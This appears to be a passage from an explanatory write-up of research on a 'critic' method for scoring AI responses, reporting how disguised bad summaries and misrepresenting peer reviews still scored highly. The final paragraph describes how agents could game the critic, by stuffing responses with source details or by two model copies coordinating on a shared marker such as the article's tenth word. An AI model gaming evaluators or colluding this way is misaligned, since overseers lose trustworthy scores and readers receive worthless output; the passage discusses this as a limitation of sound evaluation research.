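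Each comparison took one call to the same model, so the critic's advantage came from asking a different question, not from more computation. The advantage may depend on the model, though. With Llama 3.3 70B, on two of the tasks and without disguises, the judge with the source text separated good responses from bad ones more clearly than the critic did.

A response can share information with another response and still be wrong. On news articles, summaries with a deliberately added conspiracy theory scored 0.62, almost as high as the human-written reference summaries at 0.64. Faithful AI summaries scored 0.70. In peer review, reviews that misrepresented a paper's results scored 0.89, higher than real reviewers' reports at 0.82.

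The disguises were also fixed in advance, and no model was trained against the critic. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that an agent could raise its score by packing its response with details from the source, useful or not, and that their theorem doesn't cover this. Gaming the critic would be even easier for agents that can coordinate. Two copies of a model could agree to begin every summary with the article's tenth word, which would help the critic match their summaries without giving the reader any useful information.
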